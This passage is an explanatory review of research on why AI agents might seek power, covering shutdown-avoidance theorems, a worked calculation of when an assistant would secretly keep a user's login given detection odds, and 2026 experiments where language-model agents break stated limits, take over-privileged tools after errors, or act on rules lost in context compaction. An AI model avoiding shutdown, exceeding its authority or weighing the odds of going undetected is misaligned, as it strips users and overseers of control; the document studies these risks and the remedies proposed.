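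The count also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we distinguish returning the login by email, by phone and through the settings page, and give each its own independent reward, there are three end states on either side and the probability of keeping access falls to 1/2. A reader similarly objected under Turner's post that the argument seems to assume the same level of detail throughout the model. Turner agreed, and described the treatment of this problem as only the start of a theory. The assumption is more plausible for shutdown, since an agent that is off really can do fewer things.

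### Decision-makers that aren't optimal

Real agents don't follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, a reward function used in training, or a number. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting makes it choose A, a rearrangement of that setting makes it choose B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to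 A. The proof uses the same counting argument as before, with settings in place of reward functions.

An assistant that always picks the end state with the highest reward is retargetable from handing back the login to keeping it. An assistant that picks an end state at random is trivially retargetable too, because three quarters of its picks require the login. The theorem doesn't apply to an assistant that returns the login whatever its settings, because it isn't retargetable in this way. Developers would presumably want this last kind, as long as it stayed flexible about flights and hotels.

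Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. After 1,000 steps, the game can show far more distinct screens outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that selects its final screen by reward will leave the room under most reward functions. Whether a trained agent does so depends on how good its training is. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards doesn't make it leave. If a learner that can explore several rooms stays in the first because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping their values makes it leave to get the sword.

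From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will therefore produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward settings. This would make the problem worse as AI improves, but they don't prove it. People want training methods that can direct an agent towards many different outcomes, but the same flexibility could also make some behaviour constant across all those outcomes. The theorem still counts settings without accounting for which ones developers choose, and Turner and Tadepalli exclude agents whose aims match human interests.

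### Goals that fit the training

Training is meant to make some goals more likely than others, and a count over all possible goals leaves this out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for it in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal during training, and they count only goals under which its behaviour in training was optimal.

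More than one goal usually fits an agent's training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so both "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit its training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training. Some of these states are recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them. Because training covered none of these states, changing their rewards does not affect whether a goal fits the training. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping its rewards for shutdown and a recurrent state gives another goal that fits the training equally well but makes the agent avoid shutdown. If there are n suitable recurrent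 states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when n is nine.

Unlike the login example, the proof makes shutdown unattractive because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect a recurrent state's reward repeatedly. At γ = 0.99, staying in a recurrent state forever is worth 100 times its reward. If this is the only alternative to shutdown, and both rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, shutdown is optimal in only one of 200 draws. If the agent instead receives the shutdown reward at every step, as it does for end states in Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is optimal in half of the draws. Which version is more realistic depends on the goal. For example, the second seems more realistic for an assistant whose goal is for the user to be safely home, because it has no obvious reason to stop counting her as home once it is off.

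Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask others to test them. Besides the high discount rate, they assume a finite number of states and actions, no negative rewards, and an equal chance of the agent learning any of the goals that fit its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this last assumption implausible. They also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. That is much more extreme than the situation of an office assistant that meets an unfamiliar request among familiar emails.

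### Formal results since 2025

Tarsney's 2025 paper is the most general of the recent attempts. Instead of Markov decision processes with rewards over time, he uses decision trees in which each final outcome has a utility. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules nothing out in advance, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. The raised reward for returning the login would break the first condition, because the distribution would no longer treat all outcomes alike.

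Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. If the option extends what the agent can bring about in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, even if it carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Few real choices meet these conditions, however, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another.

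Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what random agents will tend to do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. So we can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

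Tarsney concludes that convergence on power predicts most about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, since almost any goal makes such power attractive. It may predict little about agents, such as a travel assistant, that operate where many others also hold power and seeking more of it has serious drawbacks. He adds that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. For example, if several friends order a pizza together and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

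Thornley's 2024 shutdown theorem, which Thorstad restates, doesn't rely on counting goals. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed, it will press the button itself. The theorem requires several conditions on how the agent forms its preferences. The most contestable is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

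*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that might remove an agent's incentive to control the future. The method trains the agent on the immediate result of each action and on an overseer's approval of that action, ignoring later rewards. The paper uses a criterion from causal diagrams, under which an agent has an incentive to control something if the agent's action affects that thing and that thing affects the agent's reward. An agent with ordinary training therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces and the rewards for that step. This resembles the login example at γ = 0, where the agent had no tendency to keep access. Much still depends on the overseer's judgement, because an overseer who approves of keeping logins could teach the agent to keep them.

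*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) gives a different explanation of power-seeking. It studies AIXI, a theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent, and a variant that predicts its own actions. It interprets one term in the variant's equations as a drive towards empowerment, roughly an agent's ability to influence what it later observes. On this reading, such agents seek positions with many options out of curiosity as well as for future reward. The result is about idealised agents and depends on this interpretation, so it is weak evidence about an assistant built from a language model.

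*The Veto Variable* (2026) calls power-seeking "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. It also stresses that the theorems describe tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any particular agent. The second point is more useful to someone deciding whether to give a particular assistant a password.

### Turner's warning

Turner has become a sharp critic of how people use these results. In May 2023, he added a note to the blog post on the strength of the effect, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real-world policies are not optimal.

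His first point is that rewarding an agent in training needn't make it aim at reward. When an agent receives a high reward, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the behaviour that led to it more likely. An assistant trained with rewards for cheap bookings might come to care about cheap bookings, or it might merely pick up the habit of checking three websites. The 3/4 in the login example is a share of reward functions, so there is no reason to expect the same share of trained assistants to keep their logins.

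This criticism applies most strongly to the 2021 theorems, because they go directly from a reward function to the policy that is optimal for it. It applies less to Turner and Tadepalli's version, which can treat reward as a setting of the training process that influences behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to pursue reward. But their version depends on the training process being retargetable, which they showed for simple learners and only argued informally for more capable ones. Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but still assume that the agent learns a goal and acts optimally on it.

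In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), Turner said he saw no good evidence that future language models would become an existential threat without anyone prompting them towards a large task. But he was worried about people building language models into agents and instructing them to complete large-scale projects.

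## Whether usefulness for most goals predicts what an agent will do

Hinton and Bostrom both argue only briefly that agents will pursue control because it is useful. Bostrom's 2012 paper claims that agents with many different final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals because they have instrumental reasons to do so". Philosophers have since examined this inference closely. They mostly accept that money, access and influence would be useful for many purposes, but they disagree about how well this usefulness predicts what an agent will do.

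### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that an agent would benefit from having resources, and the second is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. A fortune might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail anyway.

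Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would face much lower costs than we do. Gallow answers that a cost is simply something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid. He is only half right, because although an agent's desires determine whether it minds spending an afternoon on a break-in, how long the break-in takes and how likely it is to fail depend mostly on its ability.

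Thorstad draws the same distinction with a different example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow is held back by the downsides of theft rather than by scruples like these. The difference matters for AI because greater ability can reduce those downsides without changing an agent's scruples.

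### What a random goal predicts

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit on Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her, drawing the numbers independently from distributions that are symmetrical around the same average. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one is seizing a fortune and the other is gardening.

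The result changes when more choices follow. Suppose Sia is offered a new prize each day until she takes one. Waiting is better whenever any later prize beats today's, which is likely if there are many later prizes. The assistant that could return an airline login or keep it for three further uses was in the same position, so on this point Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues.

He denies that favouring options that lead to more choices later amounts to favouring survival or power. Suppose Sia can stop now and be sure to live, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Only one complete plan begins with stopping, while many begin with playing. If Sia commits to a whole plan in advance and her desires are random, she will probably pull the trigger.

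Gallow finds two other leanings. The first is that, given three or more acts, Sia somewhat favours those that leave less to chance. An act with very uncertain consequences averages over good and bad outcomes, so its expected value is usually middling and seldom the highest. In his illustration, three acts that differ in this respect have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. He doubts that this leaning favours acquiring technology, because the results are hard to predict. For a travel assistant, leaving less to chance seems more closely tied to gaining control, since direct access to the airline account leaves less to chance than waiting for the airline's emails.

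Sia also tends to preserve her current desires. Suppose that if she keeps them she can choose between two prizes, but if she changes them she will certainly take the first. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the best, she keeps them with probability 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this tendency in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

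Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He calls a goal weakly convergent if an agent with random goals is at least as likely to pursue it as not, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pursue it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. He measures power by which outcomes an agent can bring about and with what probabilities. Under his most demanding definitions, one position is more powerful than another only if it offers everything the other does. Survival roughly meets this requirement, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, as a dead one would. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore it.

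Most real choices don't fit the stricter definition, so Tarsney adds looser ones that ignore which particular outcomes are within reach. An assistant that keeps the login can no longer reach the outcome in which it returned the login, but it can reach three others. Under these looser definitions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the wider range of outcomes as the narrower one, and strictly more likely if the range is wider in every direction.

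Even these definitions leave many choices unranked, because agents want power for different purposes. Tarsney distinguishes easy-to-please agents, which are happy with most outcomes and want the power to rule out a few disasters, from hard-to-please agents, which want the power to make one of their few favourite outcomes more likely. For example, if a traveller will accept any seat as long as she arrives, her assistant has most use for the power to rebook a cancelled flight. If she cares only about one particular seat, early access to the seat map is more useful.

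Absolute power avoids this problem because it includes every other kind of power. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually with what the agent can do. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already have very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying to gain power. He also points out that even a weak prediction can be alarming, such as a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power.

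### What the argument for catastrophe needs

Thorstad is mainly interested in whether AI could permanently disempower humanity, and he argues that this conclusion needs a much stronger premise than Bostrom's. Under this premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He points out that most people pursue money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

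The usual informal argument is that people will deploy misaligned agents, whose goals are not the ones we would want them to have, and that these agents would seek power over us. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument requires agents that care far too little about whether they disempower people, or that value something else so much that it outweighs this concern.

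Defenders often point to failures in training. One agent earned rewards for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks such cases depend on systems that understand very little. He put Russell's scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused to give anyone tumours, for sensible moral reasons.

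This chat is weak evidence about agents because it shows that the model recognises a terrible plan when someone describes it and asks for an opinion. No one asks an agent for its opinion when it finds a password halfway through a task. Thorstad's broader point is stronger, and Hinton conceded part of it in his 2026 example about carbon dioxide.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, but an agent could want to keep its options open to save the whales. The claim that optimal agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense is a conjecture.

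One of Thorstad's objections uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Accepting this conclusion means accepting that there is an easy way to make AI safe. One could instead reject it because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that means no longer trusting arguments that count states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the second response.

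He also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by rearranging its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements in which he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

The best reply is that one sufficiently powerful agent could cause a catastrophe, so people who fear one may not need a claim about a wide range of agents. They would still have to explain why that agent would have such extreme goals. Thorstad's criticism matters less for delegated tasks. An assistant can keep a copy of a password without any plans against humanity, and Thorstad allows in his own examples that ordinary agents pursue modest amounts of money and power.

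### When taking control is rational

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. He sets out the conditions an agent must meet before it seeks power as a means to something else. It must make plans and carry them out, understand the world well enough to see how power would help, and consider a plan that involves taking power. It must also care about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough for it to gain power and use it.

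Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions, and that companies are working towards the rest because a good assistant needs them. Whether seeking power would then be rational overall is much less clear to him. It depends on the agent's chance of success and on four other things:

- satisfaction, or how good its best option is if it doesn't seek power
- ambition, or how much it values what it would gain
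- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes the prospect of trying and failing

He illustrates them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend the rest of her life on the run. If she likes her job, she has little reason to try.

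Carlsmith presents this as a diagram, but a rough inequality captures it. Let p be the probability of success, A the value of succeeding, I the agent's dislike of the means, F the value of a failed attempt, and S the value of the best option without seeking power. Taking control is rational if

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S

Suppose the travel assistant values the trip it can arrange within its authority at 90. Secretly saving the user's login would raise this to 95, but the assistant's aversion to doing so subtracts 2, leaving 93. If the user finds out, she cancels everything, which is worth 0. Saving the login is therefore rational only if p × 93 is greater than 90, where p is the probability that the user doesn't find out, so the assistant needs to be about 97% sure of going undetected. If the user has restricted its access so much that the authorised trip is worth only 40, a 44% chance is enough.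 Restricting an agent can therefore increase its incentive to overreach, unless the restrictions also make overreach harder.

Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping an agent's motives and shaping its options, and he thinks safety will usually depend on both. Societies prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that it's wrong and by making it difficult. He worries that these protections weaken as power becomes easier to take. In a September talk, Carlsmith (2025) imagined an office worker who could take the company's money without being punished, and who had countless ways to do it, some of which didn't involve lying. The worker no longer has to fear failure and can choose a method that doesn't trouble his conscience.

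He has superintelligence in mind, and no current assistant could easily take over the world. But small acquisitions can already be this easy. An assistant that has just read a password may need only one command to save it.

### Limited tasks and deadlines

One objection to Hinton is that most delegated tasks are small and short. Carlsmith agrees that this matters, since becoming president is a poor way to get a cup of coffee in the next five minutes, and an agent with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to hack into extra computers. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop new technology would delay the milk.

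A deadline removes the incentive to acquire control that takes too long to get or use, but it has much less effect on the incentive to acquire control that takes only a second to get. Many valuable tasks also have distant deadlines or none. Carlsmith mentions helping a company grow over five years and looking after a retirement portfolio. A monthly sales report falls in between, because each report is quick to produce but a saved password would help with all the later ones.

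The agent may also care about what happens after the task's deadline. Carlsmith warns that training could unintentionally produce a motive with no time limit. For example, an agent that learned to avoid harm might also try to minimise harm in the distant future.

Defenders of Hinton's argument can reply that extra control is always worth something, even for tasks that end, because an agent that maximises its chance of success is never completely certain of succeeding. Tarsney's result about options that extend an agent's reach in every direction supports a version of this reply, since a maximiser will take a small risk to get such an option.

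The risk worth taking to gain control depends on how much that control improves the chance of success. Suppose an assistant has a 99% chance of completing a booking, and saving a spare login would raise this to 99.5%. If the user would cancel the trip on discovering the login, saving it helps only when the chance of discovery is below about 0.5%. If the login would instead raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.95%, the limit is about 0.05%. As success becomes more certain, the incentive never quite disappears, but smaller drawbacks are enough to outweigh it. The reply is therefore strongest when gaining control has no drawbacks.

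It also assumes that the agent is a maximiser. An assistant that stops as soon as the airline confirms the booking has no reason to pursue the last half a percent. Tarsney assumes maximisation in his proofs, but he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently capable agent must be a maximiser.

### Goals that include staying within authority

Developers can also build the limits of an agent's authority into its goal, as LeCun's talk of obedient systems suggests, so that exceeding those limits would work against that goal. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh any benefit of having it, so no kind of power would be certain to attract every agent. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they can try to train an aversion to power.

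If an agent treats exceeding its authority as only one drawback among others, as in the inequality above, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. An absolute rule avoids this trade-off but requires the agent to know where its authority ends, which principals rarely spell out. The agent may then keep asking them, or look for a step that the rule doesn't quite cover. A general ban on gaining control would be too broad. Carlsmith points out that an AI that runs a company can't avoid every kind of power-seeking, only the unintended kinds.

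The rule also has to cover only the agent's own conduct. An agent that tries to minimise the total number of unauthorised actions in the world has a reason to seek control over other agents and to resist being replaced by a less careful one.

### Penalties for changing what an agent can do

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. These goals needn't be related to the task, and the penalty doesn't require anyone to define authority. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the method among its remedies.

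For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. SCALE is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

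Here is a small invented case with three auxiliary goals, in which the assistant can do nothing, book the flight, or save a spare login and book the flight:

| | Do nothing | Book | Save login and book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to arrange other travel | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Ability to send messages | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ability to buy things | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
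| Adjusted reward at λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Saving the login is the best option without the penalty, but the penalty leads the assistant to book the flight without saving it. With a scale of 10, the two ways of booking are equally good when λ is 0.25, so a less cautious assistant, with λ below 0.25, would still save the login.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. In one of them, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. The agent left the switch alone under the full method, but disabled it when only losses of ability were penalised, because staying on is a gain compared with shutting down. This is why the formula counts both gains and losses.

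A simpler version of the full method also disabled the switch, because it looked only one step ahead. After one step of doing nothing, the agent could still disable the switch in the next step, so disabling it immediately seemed to make little difference. The penalty was therefore only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would have made it 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiment's discount rate. Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent simulate several steps of inaction, which requires a good model of what will happen.

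The choice of comparison can also create strange incentives. When the researchers compared the agent's situation with a world in which it had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back so that it would break. So they switched to comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

That choice causes problems for delegated tasks. Once an assistant has the spare login, it can keep it without penalty by doing nothing. Deleting the login would reduce the assistant's abilities, which would lower its adjusted reward by about 0.2 using the numbers in the table. The method therefore discourages an agent from taking extra access, but also from giving it up later. It also treats a payment card the user offers the same as one the agent steals, since both change what the agent can do.

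Setting λ is also difficult. In the grid worlds, agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and with it their ability to do anything else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts λ based on the agent's mistakes.

### Guardrails and care

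LeCun and Hinton would both change what AI systems are built to do. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in August 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea, objective-driven AI. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, LeCun wants AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people set for them, within guardrails. The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He would also add many simple rules, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* quotes one against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

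Restricting an agent to its objectives doesn't stop it from saving the user's login, because that is also a step towards completing an objective she gave it. Guardrails have to limit what the agent does with that access, and a rule about using access only for its intended purpose is harder to write than one about knives. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun expects human-level AI to come from designs other than today's language models, and he compares making it safe to the careful engineering of aeroplanes. His proposal is meant for those future systems, so it offers little immediate protection to someone whose assistant runs on a language model.

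Hinton doesn't think people can keep a more intelligent system permanently submissive, so he wants it to care about them instead. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). An AI that cared about people would presumably refuse to give them tumours for the sake of research. But a mother has nearly all the control in her relationship with a baby and uses much of it without asking. A caring assistant might similarly decline its user's invitations without asking her, because she seemed tired.

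Hinton's proposal could therefore make it less dangerous for an AI to have control without stopping the AI from accumulating it. He seems to accept this, since he expects even a benevolent superintelligence to take charge. LeCun's guardrails are meant to keep people in charge, but they also include empathy, so the two proposals overlap. They disagree mainly about submission, which LeCun wants to build in and Hinton expects to fail once AI is more intelligent than the people it is supposed to obey.

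## How training and instructions lead language-model agents to take more access

The theorems describe agents that choose the best plan for whatever goal they have, but the agents people use in 2026 are language models, which start each task with habits from several rounds of training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large amount of human text, then trains it to respond as a helpful assistant. Models meant to work as agents also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

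A language-model agent could take more access than it needs without reasoning that access is generally useful. Researchers have proposed four main causes: rewards for finishing tasks, obstacles, missing limits, and characters learned from human text. These causes can combine, since a habit from training may appear only when the agent meets an obstacle. The four explanations still lead to different predictions.

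### Rewards for finished work

If training scores only the result, an agent that finishes the job using a forbidden account scores at least as high as one that stays within its authority. Training reinforces the violation more strongly if the account also lets the agent do more. If this explanation is right, training should make violations more common wherever they raise the score, even if the instructions clearly forbid them, and a penalty should make them rarer.

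Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested both predictions on a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. The agent can finish each of Shen's tasks while obeying every stated rule, but at least one way of breaking a rule scores higher than any obedient strategy. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs partly on its own machine and partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service accepts more, and the extra requests get real work done. Shen compared three versions of the model, with 48 attempts each:

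| | Before training | Rewarded for work only | Also penalised for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit (1 = all) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions met the task's minimum goal every time, so none needed to break the limit. Training on work alone nearly tripled the violations. It also made the model better at its job, including when it was allowed to make the extra requests, so a developer who checked only the output would have seen steady progress.

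The penalised model did much less work under the limit than the model rewarded for work alone, as expected, since so much of the extra work came from exceeding the limit. But the penalised model could still make more outside requests when allowed. In one pair of otherwise identical tasks, its requests rose from 9 to 17 when its permission widened, and it finished all the work without a violation.

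Shen's penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from the score of any attempt that breaks a rule at any point. Obedience becomes the best strategy only if

λ > best score with a violation − best score without one

If the penalty is smaller than the extra reward for breaking the rule, the agent still scores higher by breaking it. Shen could calculate that extra reward because the tasks were artificial, but a developer training an agent on ordinary office work doesn't know every shortcut or how much reward it would bring.

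A model can learn to commit violations even when only a minority of its training tasks reward them. When these tasks made up a quarter of the training data, the model at first committed profitable violations in 19% of attempts, compared with 81% for a model trained only on such tasks. After more training, its rate rose to 98%. Shen suspects that real training data inevitably contains some tasks of this kind. But the experiments used a model far smaller than the leading ones, and Shen hasn't tested whether training increases violations by as much in larger models. The agent also keeps nothing from its extra requests afterwards, so it overreaches without accumulating control.

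Language models seem to need specific training to avoid using more access than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after one model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7% of cases. Training another model directly to favour narrower tools cut its use of needlessly powerful ones from 65% to 27%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that a similar approach reduced uses of excess authority by about 7 percentage points.

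Paul Christiano, who co-invented the human-feedback training method that made ChatGPT possible, is less hopeful about penalties. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Shen's penalty largely avoids this because it uses a complete record of each attempt, which the agent can't alter, but few employers have such a record of what an office assistant did.

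The economist Daron Acemoglu also blames narrow measures such as task-completion rates. But in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he writes that he sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better.

### Obstacles and persistence

An agent that gave up at the first error message would be nearly useless, so developers train for persistence and users ask for it. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria on the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained them to be "persistent, collaborative, and resourceful", all normally desirable qualities. If obstacles prompt agents to take extra access, agents should rarely take it while the permitted route works.

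Yang and colleagues gave agents six tools for each of 544 tasks. Three had narrow access and three had broad access, and any of the six could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that only reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files. The narrow tools returned temporary connection errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began with a broad tool in only 5 tasks. It switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two, although the third was still available. The agents had permission to use all six tools, but switching gave them more access than the task needed, and a temporary connection error is a poor reason to take it.

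*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labeling tools with the access they give often delays an agent's switch to a more powerful tool instead of preventing it, especially after failures. The labels worked better alongside an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on office-style tasks with a forbidden shortcut. The agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route worked and in 37 of 210 when it didn't. In most of the cases the researchers audited, the agent had tried the official route first. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, so a real obstacle seems to matter much more than urgent wording. However, calling a task critical isn't quite the same as ordering an agent never to give up. In a small follow-up with two Gemini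 models and the official route still closed, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, they took the shortcut in only 4.

Models also react differently to the same obstacle. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three recent models software repairs with a test requirement that no correct fix could meet, and varied what else they learned, such as what other agents had done. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 emphasised the scope of the task and where a claim came from. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mostly disregarded what other agents had done but engaged with apparent authority. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that hacked outside systems cited their peers as a reason to continue, in a passage quoted by The Korea Times: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If some models stop at an impossible task and others don't,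 the task alone can't explain their behaviour.

### Missing limits

An agent can only follow a limit that has been made clear to it. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues replaced the ban on the shortcut with a vague policy, use of the shortcut rose by 4.8 percentage points.

A limit can also disappear halfway through a task. A language model can read only a certain amount of text at once, called its context. When the record of a long task gets too big, the program running the agent has a model summarise the older part, and the agent continues with the summary. This is called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. It refuses a request to send a contract to an external lawyer. It then works through a long thread of files and messages, and the program compacts the history. The summary records the state of the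 work but leaves out the rule, so the next time someone asks, the assistant sends the contract.

Chen tested seven models on nine rules. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after compaction had summarized the context, the models broke rules in 30% of episodes. To check whether the missing rule was responsible, Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, a summary that left out the rule, and the model broke it 60% of the time. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the violations stopped.

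Compaction had the largest effect on rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for broad safety norms, which models often refuse to break anyway because of their training. In a smaller test, violations did not increase for rules in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the program preserved, but rose by 50 points for rules in a user's instruction. A traveller who tells her assistant in the chat to leave her colleagues' appointments alone therefore has the weaker protection. Chen proposes copying the rule back in after every compaction, which prevented all violations in the main test and added about 47 tokens, or word fragments, to the context.

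In these tests, however, someone asks for the forbidden action, so the agent that emails the lawyer once the rule is gone is following instructions. Missing limits explain why nothing stops an agent, but not why it seeks access that nobody mentioned.

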